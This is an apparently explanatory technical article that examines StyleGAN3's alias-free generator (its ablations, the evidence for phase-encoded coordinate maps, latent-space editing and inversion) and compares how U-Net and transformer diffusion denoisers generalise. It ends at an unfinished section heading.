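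The effect of the noise depends on what else is in the network. Removing it from B lowered EQ-T from 16.23 to 15.81, but putting it back into the finished StyleGAN3-T lowered EQ-T from 63.01 to 24.46, raising the pixel error from 0.0014 to 0.12. These results are compatible. If noise also contributed an independent error of 0.12 in B, where the total was 0.31, removing it would have raised EQ-T by only about 0.7 dB, which a difference between training runs could easily hide. Anyone who removes cues one at a time from a network with several may therefore wrongly conclude that each is harmless.

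The team made other changes to the finished StyleGAN3-T:

| Change to StyleGAN3-T | FID | EQ-T (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.62 | 63.01 |
| Noise restored | 4.96 | 24.46 |
| StyleGAN2's layer schedule restored | 4.64 | 45.20 |
| Input waves no longer movable | 5.93 | 64.57 |
| Path length penalty restored | 5.00 | 68.36 |
| Half as many feature maps | 7.43 | 63.14 |
| Twice as many feature maps | 3.80 | 66.61 |

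FID and EQ-T are largely independent here. Changing the size of the network changed the FID from 3.80 to 7.43, while EQ-T stayed at 63 dB or more. Restoring the old layer schedule barely changed the FID but lowered EQ-T by 18 dB. Someone tracking only the FID would have missed the effect of the layer schedule.

The path length penalty is another reason to be careful with EQ-T. The penalty discourages the picture from changing as the latent vector moves, so it should encourage texture sticking, yet EQ-T improved. Karras and colleagues suspect the pictures had become slightly blurrier. A blurred picture changes less under a small shift, so a generator can score well on EQ-T partly by drawing less detail.

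Similar tests on StyleGAN3-R show how strong the filters have to be. Without the temporary doubling of resolution around the nonlinearity, EQ-T fell from 66.65 to 39.96 dB, but FID improved slightly, from 4.50 to 4.38, and training took 35% less time. Increasing the resolution by a factor of four instead of two raised EQ-T to 74.21 dB and more than doubled the training time. Upsampling filters that covered four points instead of six lowered EQ-T by 9 dB. Each result comes from one trained network, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between seeds, so the small differences in FID may be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise in EQ-T as large as the one from 16 to 63 dB.

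### Quality, cost and suitable training data

At full resolution, the team trained StyleGAN2 (in configuration B), StyleGAN3-T and StyleGAN3-R on six sets of images. StyleGAN2's EQ-T ranged from 13.58 to 18.77 dB, and the new generators scored between 59 and 67 dB on every set. The FIDs were close:

| Training images | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3-T | StyleGAN3-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, not aligned | 3.79 | 3.67 | 3.66 |
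| Faces, aligned | 2.70 | 2.79 | 3.07 |
| Painted faces, not aligned | 18.98 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Painted faces, aligned | 15.22 | 15.11 | 15.33 |
| Animal faces | 4.62 | 4.04 | 4.40 |
| Beaches | 5.03 | 4.32 | 4.57 |

StyleGAN2 had its clearest lead on aligned photographs of faces. The eyes in these photographs are always at nearly the same pixels, so a generator that can use absolute pixel positions may have an advantage.

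The videos show directly that texture sticking has gone. Fur, brushstrokes and cracked paint move with the subject, while in StyleGAN2 they mostly stay in place. EQ-T is only indirect evidence, because it tests shifts of the whole picture, not a head turning. Teeth in StyleGAN3 still don't move correctly when a face turns, even though its EQ-T on those faces is above 61 dB. Karras and colleagues suspect the discriminator, which they did not make equivariant and which may have learned to give higher scores to front teeth at certain pixels. They had noticed the fault in the first StyleGAN, and removing progressive growing and then aliasing has not fully fixed it.

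On the beach pictures, the new generators also seemed to render a narrower range of scene layouts correctly, a weakness that the FID did not capture. The team suspects that without noise inputs, the network has to use some of its capacity to produce randomness. They would like to reintroduce noise in a form that moves with the picture.

For 1024×1024 faces, StyleGAN2 had 30.0 million parameters and took 1,106 GPU hours to train, StyleGAN3-T had 22.3 million and took 1,576, and StyleGAN3-R had 15.8 million and took 2,248. StyleGAN3-R took twice as long as StyleGAN2, despite being the smallest, because it spends much of its time on filtering. Karras and colleagues also tried another way to get rotation equivariance, testing at 256×256 a version of StyleGAN3-T with built-in symmetry under quarter turns. It reached an EQ-R of only 17.07, compared with 40.48 for StyleGAN3-R, and trained almost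 twice as slowly. The whole project took 1,876 training runs and about 225 megawatt hours of electricity.

Karras and colleagues expect equivariant generators to have trouble when the training images contain aliasing. For example, if black-and-white cartoons are shrunk carelessly, every pixel stays black or white and the edges form stair-steps. An equivariant generator has to be able to move its picture by half a pixel, which would turn some edge pixels grey, but the discriminator's training images contain no grey. The team lists letterboxed pictures, low-quality JPEGs and retro pixel graphics as similar cases, in which a generator may do better if it can use the pixel grid. They met the problem with AFHQ, a collection of animal faces. Poor resizing had left stair-steps in the original version, and their models had trouble converging until they rebuilt the collection from the uncropped photographs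 with a better filter.

Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) later found in *StyleGAN-XL* that StyleGAN3 did badly on ImageNet, whose photographs are far more varied than faces. At 128×128, its FID was 53.57 after a fixed amount of training. The FID fell to 12.24 with the same type of generator layers and a different training method, including a discriminator that uses pretrained networks, so the equivariant layers were not the main obstacle. Their generator used the layers of StyleGAN3-T because, in early tests on complex data, StyleGAN3-R produced overly symmetric, kaleidoscope-like images.

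For the text-to-image model *StyleGAN-T*, Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023) returned to StyleGAN2's layers and noise inputs, although three of them had worked on StyleGAN3. They argued that no successful text-to-image model was equivariant, that equivariance requires more computation, and that large image collections usually violate its assumptions about the training data. They kept StyleGAN3's Fourier features as the input, but configuration B suggests that these will not make such a generator equivariant. A researcher who finds Fourier features in a design therefore can't assume that its later layers handle position as StyleGAN3's do.

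Later papers apply the signal-processing approach to networks other than GANs. *UNet-AF (2026)* uses filtered nonlinearities and gentler downsampling in U-Nets. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models (2025)* adapts the idea to Stable Diffusion, where the network's input comes from a separate encoder and can't simply be replaced with sine waves.

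## Phase signals and coordinate systems inside StyleGAN3

StyleGAN3 has no learned constant, no noise and very little aliasing, so its layers can get position only from the sine waves at the input. To see how the layers use it, Karras and colleagues plotted feature maps from StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3-T and StyleGAN3-R. All the StyleGAN2 maps seemed to encode magnitude, but some of the StyleGAN3 maps contained waves, which the team concluded encode phase. The waves looked somewhat better defined in StyleGAN3-R than in StyleGAN3-T.

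According to the team, detail on a surface needs a coordinate system. If skin pores are to stay on a cheek while the head turns, the layers that draw them need each pixel's distance from the edge of the cheek, rather than from the edge of the picture. StyleGAN2 can manage without such a system because it can place pores by the pixel grid, which is why they stick to the screen.

The project page, *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks (StyleGAN3)*, includes a video of the activations. The page describes signals at several scales that seem to be phase signals and that follow the features visible in the finished image.

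### A position stored as an angle

A wave's phase is the point it has reached in its cycle, measured as an angle from 0° to 360°. If a wave repeats every P pixels, moving it by d pixels turns its phase by 360·d/P degrees. A shift of 3 pixels turns a 64-pixel wave by about 17° and an 8-pixel wave by 135°. The short wave is therefore much more sensitive to small movements, but it repeats so often that its phase alone leaves the position ambiguous:

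| Position (pixels) | Phase of the 64-pixel wave | Phase of the 8-pixel wave |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17° | 135° |
| 11 | 62° | 135° |
| 19 | 107° | 135° |
| 27 | 152° | 135° |
| 35 | 197° | 135° |

The long wave shows which cycle of the short wave a position is in, and the short wave gives the place within that cycle. If a layer can read each phase to within 10°, the long wave alone gives the position to within 1.8 pixels, and the short wave narrows this to 0.2 pixels. Neighbouring rows of the table differ by 45° on the long wave, so a 10° error never leads to the wrong row.

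If the wave were 512 pixels long instead of 64, neighbouring rows would differ by only 5.6°, and the same error could lead to the wrong cycle. A network that must go from very long waves to very short ones therefore needs some of intermediate length.

One feature map isn't enough to store a phase, because the cosine of the phase has the same value at 60° and 300°. The layer also needs a second map with the wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Together, the two maps give a point on a circle, as in the two-channel generator B described at the start. Someone who inspects one unit at a time will see stripes but miss the phase.

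A later layer can build a wave that peaks at any phase by adding the two maps in such a pair with suitable weights. To draw a pore at position 27, for example, it could add a copy of the long wave that peaks at 152° to a copy of the short one that peaks at 135°. The sum is 2 at position 27, about 1.71 at positions 19 and 35, and about 1.70 at positions 26 and 28. If the layer then subtracts 1.75 and applies its nonlinearity, only position 27 keeps a positive value. Ordinary layers could carry out such a computation, but Karras and colleagues did not trace one in their networks.

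Waves that move with a surface keep a detail at the same place on it. Suppose the two waves lie on a cheek 64 pixels wide, with the pore at pixel 27, 42% of the way across. The head then turns until the cheek is only 32 pixels wide. If the waves follow the cheek, their wavelengths shrink to 32 and 4 pixels, and the phases 152° and 135° now meet at pixel 13.5, still 42% of the way across. If the waves stayed fixed to the screen, the pore would remain at pixel 27, now 84% of the way across.

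The style scales could also move details slightly. Since they act on each channel separately, a style may double one map of a pair and leave the other unchanged. At a phase of 45°, both maps have the value 0.71. Doubling the second changes the angle to about 63°, which shifts an 8-pixel wave by 0.4 pixels. The same scaling would only make a magnitude map stronger or weaker.

### From slow input waves to fast ones

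On the project page, Karras and colleagues hypothesise that local waves with particular orientations form a basis for hierarchical localisation, in which coarse signals fix the rough position of a feature and finer signals refine it. A layer needs waves in at least two directions to locate a point, because a wave that runs from left to right gives no information about height. Karras and colleagues add that the design seems to make it natural for the network to build these waves from the low-frequency waves at its input.

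StyleGAN3's input contains no more than two cycles across the picture, which in a 1024-pixel image means waves of 512 pixels or longer. Nonlinearities generally produce multiples of a wave's frequency. Squaring, for example, doubles it. If an object's movement shifts the phase of the input wave by 20°, the phase of the doubled wave shifts by 40°, which is the correct shift for a wave of half the length. Each doubling therefore preserves the position, provided that the grid is fine enough to hold the new wave.

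In a 256×256 StyleGAN3-T, the filter cutoffs start at 2 cycles across the picture and double every two layers. The cutoff reaches 4 cycles, the frequency of a 64-pixel wave, in the third layer, and 32 cycles, the frequency of an 8-pixel wave, in the ninth. Finer waves can therefore appear only in later layers, which imposes a coarse-to-fine order.

Aliasing breaks this process. In the earlier example of a squared wave sampled at too few points, the false wave moved left when the object moved right. Layers that receive such signals can't rely on them to find the object, which may be why no phase maps were apparent in StyleGAN2. Alias-free layers therefore allow a phase code, but training might still have found another solution.

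The hypothesis also has a gap, because Karras and colleagues do not explain how even waves come to bend around a nose. The input waves run evenly across the whole picture, the style scales are the same at every position, and the noise is gone, so the outline of the face has to arise from the way the waves combine.

The clearer patterns in StyleGAN3-R may come from its use of 1×1 convolutions. These give a layer little ability to compute a pixel's position from its neighbours, so having the position encoded in the channels would help. But StyleGAN3-R also has twice as many feature maps, which could make clear waves easier to find.

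### Three maps and a video

The published evidence for phase maps is the picture and the video. The picture shows three feature maps per network, combined as the red, green and blue channels of one colour image. Karras and colleagues are more confident in the introduction than in the results. In the introduction, they state as fact that the internal representations include coordinate systems that attach detail to surfaces. In the results, they write that StyleGAN2's maps "seem to" encode magnitudes and that "some of" the new maps encode phase.

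The paper and its appendices give no number for "some" phase maps and no rule for deciding whether a map is one. A 1024×1024 StyleGAN2 has 6,048 channels with their own style scale, so three maps are a tiny sample. Even if the team had drawn them at random, three maps without waves would be compatible with a network in which 60% of the maps are waves, since three draws would miss them all about 6% of the time. The team presumably looked at many more maps than it printed, but readers can't check how typical the printed ones are.

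Karras and colleagues already had a method that could have been used to count the feature maps with regular stripes. To compare generated faces with photographs, they calculated power spectra, which measure the strength of each frequency, and averaged them over 70,000 images. Regular stripes in a feature map would appear in its power spectrum as a peak away from zero frequency. The spectrum would not show that the offset of the stripes matters, because it discards offsets.

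Stripes can also come from a fine texture in the image. A map that responds strongly to each strand of hair will look striped, and it will follow the head because the hair does. That would be a magnitude code for the texture. Waves on a smooth area such as a forehead would be better evidence of a coordinate system, because nothing visible there is striped. It isn't clear from the descriptions of the picture and the video which case applies.

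The high EQ-T scores do not show whether the feature maps hold magnitudes or phases either. The metric changes phase only at the input, by shifting the input waves. In a shift-equivariant network, every feature map moves with the input whether it holds a magnitude or a phase, so a score of 63 dB is equally compatible with both.

Two looping videos of a generated head moving slightly and changing its expression give better support. The head moves relative to the picture, unlike in the EQ-T test, and in StyleGAN3 its hair and skin texture move with it. In videos of beaches, StyleGAN2 tends to fade details in and out from a mostly fixed viewpoint, while StyleGAN3 produces apparent turns and camera movements. The team hand-picked the examples to show these effects. The videos show that StyleGAN3 attaches most details to surfaces, which a surface coordinate system would explain, but they don't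 show that the wave-like maps act as that coordinate system.

Editing the maps would directly test whether they encode position or texture strength. A researcher could take a pair of maps with an 8-pixel wave, shift the wave's phase by 90° on one cheek only, and run the remaining layers. If the pair encodes position, detail on that cheek should move by 2 pixels. If it encodes texture strength, the texture should change but stay in place. Karras and colleagues report no such experiment.

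It is also unclear which design change produced the phase maps. The StyleGAN3 paper goes from StyleGAN2 to StyleGAN3-T in eight steps but shows activations only for the first and last models. In the paper's table of six datasets and its sample images, "StyleGAN2" means configuration B, which already has sine waves as its input, but the activation figure doesn't specify the configuration. If it shows configuration B, then sine waves at the input are not enough to produce visible phase maps, and the cause lies in the later steps. If it shows the original StyleGAN2, the new input could be the whole explanation.

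The team had trained a network for every step, so it could have answered this question by plotting more activations. Comparing training runs of the same design would have required new networks. That comparison might matter here, because Karras and colleagues observed that removing the output skips, before they added the new normalisation, generally made training runs differ more from one another.

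### How a label-based tool would read a wave

The method Bau and colleagues used on Progressive GAN would have trouble with a phase map. The method labels a unit if the unit's mask has an IoU above 0.05 with an object's mask and agrees with it on more than 75% of the pixels.

Suppose a map has stripes across the whole picture, with high values on half of the pixels, and an object covers 20% of the picture. If the stripes are unrelated to the object, they cover half of it. The two masks then share 10% of the pixels and together cover 60%, so the IoU is 0.17 and the unit easily passes the first test. The masks agree on 50% of the pixels, the 10% that both include and the 40% that neither includes, so the unit fails the second test.

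The method also tunes the threshold for each unit, however, and the outcome depends on it:

| Share of pixels in the unit's mask | IoU with the object | Agreement | Label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 50% | No |
| 8% | 0.061 | 75.2% | Yes |
| 5% | 0.042 | 77% | No |

For an object of this size, a mask that covers about 6.3% to 8.3% of the picture passes both tests even though the stripes and the object are unrelated. The range is wider for a smaller object, running from about 9% to 19% for one that covers 10% of the picture. A count of labelled units could therefore include phase maps that were labelled by chance.

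A wave that appears only on the object causes a different error. Its crests cover half of the object and nothing else, so the IoU is 0.5 and the agreement is 90%. The unit would get a confident label, such as "face", which correctly describes where it is active. But both scores stay the same if the wave shifts by a quarter of a cycle, because its crests still cover half of the face.

The causal test of Bau and colleagues has a similar weakness. It compares an image made with the units forced to a high value to one made with them set to zero. A constant has no phase, so both interventions erase the wave. Detail may be misplaced in both images, but they could contain nearly the same amount of the object, and the measured effect would then be close to zero.

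### Generators with coordinates by design

Some generators receive a coordinate system explicitly, which makes it easier to test what it does. *Image Generators with Conditionally-Independent Pixel Synthesis* (2020) describes a GAN that computes every pixel separately, using two position codes for each pixel: Fourier features and a set of learned numbers called coordinate embeddings. The researchers set each code to zero in turn. Without the coordinate embeddings, the generated faces lost fine detail, such as facial hair and the strands of the forelock.

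The embeddings also contained the key points of an average face. Fine detail in that network, then, depends on a code tied to the pixel grid. Zeroing the code is a crude test, since it gives later layers an input they never met in training, but it is better evidence of the code's role than a picture of the code. Karras and colleagues note that generators of this type use similar 1×1 convolutions but do not solve texture sticking, because they have either no hierarchy of resolutions or a shallow one that still aliases.

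*CoordGAN* (2022) ties its coordinate system to the object. The generator's input is a correspondence map, which matches each pixel to a point on a shared template, so the tip of the nose gets the same coordinates in every face. The network passes this map through a convolution and a sine function and uses the result in place of StyleGAN's learned constant. Separate mapping networks control structure and texture. When the researchers removed the connections that supply the map to several layers, the part of the network that learns the coordinates picked up only coarse and inaccurate structure, such as the direction a face is looking.

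*CoordGAN*'s coordinates can be inspected directly because its architecture specifies where they are. In StyleGAN3, a researcher would first have to find them. If they have the same meaning in every picture, the tip of the nose should produce the same combination of phases in different faces. The claim made for StyleGAN3 is only that the waves follow the surface within one picture, and such waves could still have different phases at the same point on different faces.

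*StyleGAN-Canvas* (Zheng, 2023) also takes StyleGAN3's internal behaviour as given. It replaces the input waves with feature maps computed by an encoder from a user's picture, and adds direct links from the encoder to the first layers of the generator. Because StyleGAN3's signals represent continuous functions, Zheng worried that these links would disturb the generator and moved them to just before the filtered nonlinearity. Versions with no links or one link produced nothing sensible after 800,000 training images, while versions with two to five links worked. After training at 512×512, the generator also produced 2048×512 pictures from wider inputs, with no visible loss of quality.

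Such a generator can evidently work without the original sine waves when it gets spatial information from elsewhere. But Zheng did not look for phase maps, so the experiment does not show whether the new input changed them.

*Counting Phases and Faces Using Bayesian Thermodynamic Integration* (2022) studies StyleGAN3 with tools from statistical physics, where "phase" means a state of matter such as ice or water rather than the phase of a wave. The researchers generated 500,000 vectors with the mapping network while varying two parameters of its input, and found two lines along which the output changed as it would at a phase transition. Their result concerns the mapping network and has no bearing on waves in the feature maps.

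### Changes in the latent spaces

The evidence on feature maps is visual, but Alaluf and colleagues measured how StyleGAN3's latent spaces differ from StyleGAN2's. They scored each space on disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Completeness is high if each attribute, such as smiling, depends on a single channel. If three channels all control smiling and nothing else, disentanglement is high but completeness is low. Informativeness measures how accurately classifiers can predict the attributes from a latent vector.

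The table gives the three scores in that order for StyleGAN2 and two StyleGAN3 generators, one trained on aligned faces and one on unaligned faces.

| Space | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3, aligned | StyleGAN3, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z (random vectors) | 0.31 / 0.21 / 0.72 | 0.37 / 0.27 / 0.80 | 0.36 / 0.26 / 0.80 |
| W (after the mapping network) | 0.54 / 0.57 / 0.97 | 0.47 / 0.43 / 0.94 | 0.45 / 0.41 / 0.94 |
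| S (per-channel scales) | 0.75 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.76 / 0.99 | 0.79 / 0.85 / 0.99 |

W got worse on all three scores, and completeness fell the most, by a quarter. S remained the most disentangled space in every generator. In the aligned StyleGAN3, each S channel is more specific to a single attribute than in StyleGAN2, but each attribute is spread over more channels.

The two StyleGAN3 generators differ by at most 0.02 on each of W's scores, which makes it less likely that the drop in W's scores is due to chance. In S they differ by about 0.1, so small changes there mean little. This comparison is only a rough substitute for a seed baseline, because the two generators also differ in their training images and there is just one StyleGAN2. The StyleGAN2 disentanglement scores equal those Wu and colleagues published, so Alaluf's team may have copied them. If so, small differences in procedure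 could account for part of the gap between StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3.

The scores also don't show which design change affected W. Alias-free filtering is one candidate, but StyleGAN3 also cut the mapping network from eight layers to two and dropped two training penalties. The table suggests that the change to the mapping network is responsible, since the network raises disentanglement from Z to W by 0.23 in StyleGAN2 but by only 0.10 in the aligned StyleGAN3.

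A study of StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 gives some support to this explanation. In *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) pointed out that scores like those above depend on the chosen attributes and on the classifiers that label them. They proposed a measure called distortion that needs neither. At a given point in latent space, they find the main directions in which the network's output varies. They then divide the difference between these directions at two random points by the difference at two neighbouring points. The ratio is low if one set of directions works everywhere, as in a well-disentangled space.

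Distortion was lowest in the last two of the mapping network's eight layers, and it tracked the classifier-based scores closely in two of three models and moderately in the standard StyleGAN2. Depth therefore seems to help, but the early layers of a deep network aren't equivalent to a complete two-layer network, so the proper test is to train StyleGAN3 with eight mapping layers. The phase maps aren't needed to explain W's decline, and Alaluf and colleagues did not examine feature maps.

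### What broke in editing and inversion

Part of the change in the latent space comes from the way StyleGAN3 handles pose. A copy of w enters the network at 16 places, and the first copy sets the rotation and shift of the input waves. When Alaluf and colleagues changed only the second copy, the face rotated in the picture, but its shape and eyes changed too. When they fixed the first two copies and randomised the rest, every face kept the same pose. The first two copies therefore determine the pose, and the second also affects other features.

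Edits in W showed the same kind of mixing. Directions for attributes such as smiling were generally more entangled in the generator trained on unaligned faces. The team suspects this is partly because the classifiers that label the faces were trained only on aligned ones. Curved paths through the latent space, which often give cleaner edits in StyleGAN2, did not solve the problem. Edits in S kept the background and the person's identity, and also worked on animals and landscapes.

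W+, the space in which each layer gets its own vector, is more fragile in StyleGAN3. When the team drew the vectors at random, both generators produced unnatural faces, but StyleGAN3's had many more faults, and its images deteriorated quickly as the vectors moved away from W. Karras and colleagues had found that combining two vectors, one for the coarse layers and one for the fine ones, rarely broke the image, even without the training step meant to support this. The two findings are compatible because sixteen unrelated vectors are a much harsher test than two.

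This fragility matters for inversion because the encoders that perform it usually work in W+. On aligned photographs of celebrities, the more accurate of two encoders at reconstruction scored 0.60 for preserving identity in StyleGAN3, compared with 0.66 in StyleGAN2. Its perceptual error rose from 0.13 to 0.17, and its time per image from 0.37 to 0.52 seconds. Edits of its reconstructions showed artefacts, especially along the hair. The other encoder, designed to stay closer to W, gave much better edits, and the difference between the two encoders was larger than in StyleGAN2.

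Encoders trained on tilted and off-centre faces did worse, so Alaluf and colleagues trained theirs only on aligned faces. For a tilted photograph, they first straighten the face and find its latent vectors, then rotate and shift the input waves to restore its original angle and position. This works even with a generator trained only on aligned faces.

Shifting the waves can also extend an image beyond its original borders. If a video frame cuts off the top of someone's head, generating the frame again with the waves moved down produces the missing strip, which can then be joined to the original.

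## From U-Net to transformer in diffusion models

StyleGAN3 changed how a generator handles position, but it was still a stack of convolutions. Diffusion models changed more when engineers replaced the convolutional U-Net with a transformer. Both kinds of network learn to remove noise from an image, so researchers can run the same test on each. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues found that U-Net denoisers work through oscillating patterns that follow the contours of the image. In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024), An, Wang and colleagues found such patterns in a second U-Net but not in a transformer.

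### The denoising task and the two networks

A noisy training image is y = x + σε, where x is the clean image, ε the random noise and σ its strength. The network learns to estimate x from y by minimizing the squared error. The best estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y. If a noisy pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1), the best estimate is grey (0.5). At high noise the estimate is blurry, so during generation the model removes only a little noise before it estimates again. Estimating the noise instead, as described earlier, is equivalent, because subtracting σ times the estimated noise from y gives the estimated image.

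An's team used a U-Net with four stages. The grid halves from one stage to the next, and the network has a few attention layers where the grid is coarsest.

A diffusion transformer keeps one grid of patches from the first layer to the last. Each layer combines attention with a small network called an MLP, which processes each patch separately. Attention computes three lists of numbers for each patch, called its query, key and value. It multiplies the query of one patch with the keys of all patches, which gives one score per pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the patch's update is the average of the values, weighted by these shares:

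Attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The attention map is the grid of all the shares. A convolution is like an attention map with the same pattern in every row and zero shares for everything except close neighbours. A transformer can approximate such a map only by learning it in training.

### The Jacobian of a denoiser

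If one pixel of the noisy image gets slightly brighter, many pixels of the output change. The Jacobian is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the change in output pixel i per unit of change in input pixel j. An 80×80 image with one brightness channel has 6,400 pixels, so its Jacobian has about 41 million entries.

An eigenvector of the denoiser's Jacobian is a pattern that keeps its shape when a little of it is added to the input. The output changes by the same pattern, multiplied by a number called the eigenvalue. The denoiser keeps patterns with eigenvalues near 1 and removes those with eigenvalues near 0.

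A denoiser for two-pixel images might replace both pixels with their average, turning 0.9 and 0.7 into 0.8 and 0.8. Every entry of its Jacobian is 0.5. One eigenvector is (1, 1), the brightness the pixels share, with eigenvalue 1. The other is (1, −1), the difference between them, with eigenvalue 0. This denoiser treats every difference as noise. If an edge ran between the two pixels, a better denoiser would keep the difference, and both eigenvalues would be near 1. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a good denoiser therefore depend on the image.

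If a network has no additive constants and its Jacobian is symmetric, the eigenvectors describe everything it does to an image:

f(y) = Σ_k λ_k(y) ⟨y, e_k(y)⟩ e_k(y)

Here e_k is an eigenvector, λ_k is its eigenvalue, and ⟨y, e_k⟩ is the amount of that pattern in y. The denoiser breaks the noisy image y into these patterns, shrinks each one and adds them back together. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed the additive constants from their networks, and the Jacobians of such networks are approximately symmetric.

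### Oscillating patterns in U-Nets

Their main network was a U-Net with 7.6 million weights, trained on 80×80 face photographs from CelebA. They varied the size of the training set from 1 image to 100,000 and trained two networks at each size, on sets with no images in common. With up to 100 images, each network reproduced its own training images. With 100,000, both networks produced nearly the same new face from the same starting noise, so the learned function barely depended on which photographs the network was trained on. This result is a rough baseline for the later comparison, although it concerns generated images and not the eigenvectors.

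Kadkhodaie and colleagues then used the network trained on 100,000 faces to compute the eigenvectors for one noisy test face. The eigenvectors oscillated along the contours of the face and inside its smooth areas, and the oscillations became finer as the eigenvalue fell. The researchers call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

Denoising photographs might require these patterns, or the network might tend to produce them whatever the data. To find out which, the team trained denoisers on artificial images. One set consisted of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, for which rippling patterns are known to be nearly optimal. On these images, the networks' output improved as the noise fell at close to the best rate theoretically possible.

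Another set contained only disks that varied in five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness, and background brightness. At low noise, the ideal denoiser for these images keeps five patterns and removes everything else. The trained U-Net kept those five, but also ripples along the edge of the disk and in the background. These let some noise through, and the denoiser fell short of the best possible rate. The ripples did not help with this task, so they must come from the network or its training.

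In a third test, the team shuffled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random rearrangement for every image. An ideal denoiser would do as well on these as on the original faces, since it could undo the shuffle, but the trained denoiser did substantially worse.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues presume that the ripples come from convolutions, whose eigenvectors are sine waves, and that nonlinearities bend the ripples around the contours. One of their controls supports this. When they repeated some of the tests with a plain network of 21 convolutional layers, which keeps the grid the same size throughout, they found ripples there too, so the U-Net's changing grid sizes are not necessary to produce them.

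### The same test on a transformer

An and colleagues trained a U-Net and a small diffusion transformer on sets of 10 to 100,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels. They sized the two networks to need almost the same amount of computation, about 303 billion operations for the U-Net. Both worked directly on pixels, and each transformer patch was a single pixel.

| | U-Net (Kadkhodaie) | U-Net (An) | Transformer (An) |
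|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 80×80, one channel | 32×32, colour | 32×32, colour |
| Weights | 7.6 million | 109.6 million | about 14 million, by a count from its layer sizes |
| Attention | none | a few layers on the coarsest grid | all 12 layers |
| Noise level given to the network | no | yes | yes |
| Trained to estimate | the clean image | the noise | the noise |
| Eigenvectors after 100,000 images | ripples | ripples | sparse, irregular patterns |

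The two U-Nets differ in almost every row and still produce ripples, so the ripples don't depend on a particular size or recipe. The transformer showed sparse, random-looking patterns with both 10 and 100,000 training images, while the U-Net's patterns changed a great deal. With 10 images, the U-Net's leading eigenvectors resembled the input image and had far larger eigenvalues than the rest, which An and colleagues interpreted as a sign of memorisation.

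They also compared how well the networks generalise. They measured denoising error as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, on 300 training images and 300 test images, and took the difference. A gap of 3 dB means the error is twice as large on the test images. With 100,000 training images, both networks had small gaps and nearly the same PSNR. With 1,000 and 10,000 images, the transformer's gap was much smaller than the U-Net's. The curves are averages over three models trained on different shuffles of the data, and the variation between the models was negligible.

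An and colleagues matched the two models' computation but not their number of weights. The U-Net has about eight times as many, which would help it memorise 1,000 images, so the transformer's smaller gap may be due as much to its size as to its design. They also reduced the transformer's weights by having two of its 12 layers reuse the weights of two others. This shrank the gap a little, but the reduction in weights was much smaller than a factor of eight.

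This objection doesn't apply to the eigenvectors at 100,000 images, where both networks generalise well. There is also separate evidence that the difference comes from the architecture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) averages a related measure over random weights before training, so neither the data nor the training recipe can have affected it. Its results are consistent with U-Nets favouring ripples, while the transformer does not appear to favour them.

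The same study reports that many of the transformer's eigenvalues are equal, especially with larger patches. This makes pictures of the eigenvectors harder to interpret, because any mixture of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector, and the software may return an arbitrary mixture. If 50 ripples shared an eigenvalue, their mixtures could look like noise. An's transformer used the smallest possible patches, which should make the problem milder, but comparing whole groups of eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues would be safer than looking at single ones.

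The order of the eigenvectors also depends on which Jacobian is used. An and colleagues use the Jacobian of the estimated noise. For a given σ, it has the same eigenvectors as the Jacobian of the estimated image, but a pattern with a large eigenvalue in one has a small eigenvalue in the other.

The Jacobian also describes only the relation between input and output. Two denoisers that compute the same function have the same Jacobian, even if one uses a magnitude code internally and the other a phase code. The test can show that two networks compute different functions, but it can't detect a change of code that leaves the function unchanged. The two trained networks here do compute different functions. At any noise level, the data completely determine the ideal denoiser and its Jacobian, which equals the covariance of the possible clean images divided by σ². Two ideal denoisers would therefore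 have the same Jacobian eigenvectors. Since the trained networks' eigenvectors differ, at least one of the networks must depart from the ideal, although their denoising errors are almost the same.

### Attention that becomes local

Ripples did not explain how the transformer generalises, so An and colleagues examined its attention maps. When the model was trained on 10 images, every output patch drew on much the same combination of input patches, regardless of its position. When it was trained on 100,000 images, attention concentrated on the input patches around each output patch. The maps looked similar across the six images the team compared.

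To test whether this locality helps, they restricted attention in some layers to a window around each pixel, from 3×3 in the first restricted layer to 13×13 in the sixth. The table gives the FID of the 12-layer transformer for three placements of these windows.

| Layers with windows | Faces, 10,000 images | Faces, 100,000 images | ImageNet, 10,000 images | ImageNet, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
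| None | 9.69 | 2.63 | 52.57 | 17.31 |
| First six | 8.46 | 2.55 | 43.87 | 18.07 |
| Every other layer | 11.89 | 2.50 | 37.64 | 18.43 |
| Last six | 18.07 | 2.43 | 59.85 | 17.58 |

With 10,000 images, windows in the early layers improved the FID on both datasets, and windows in the last layers made it worse. With 100,000 images, placement mattered little. Tighter windows had stronger effects, helping when data were scarce and hurting when there were enough images to learn from. Using windows of 3×3 to 7×7 in nine early layers cut the FID on ImageNet from 52.57 to 29.25 with 10,000 images, but raised it from 17.31 to 23.79 with 100,000.

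This is the cleanest comparison in the study because only the windows differ. At 10,000 images, early windows improved results on all six datasets and at both model sizes, but the size of any one improvement is less certain. On photographs of towers, the unrestricted transformer scored 10.56 in one run and 13.90 in another with a new random seed, a new data split and a doubled batch size. This difference is larger than the gain on faces. The team also computed the FID against the training images, so a model that copied them would have scored well. The PSNR gap, which early windows also reduced, is better evidence of generalisation.

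An and colleagues published no Jacobians for the windowed transformers. Those Jacobians would have shown whether local layers are enough to produce ripples or whether ripples require the fixed weights of a convolution.

### A theory built on patches

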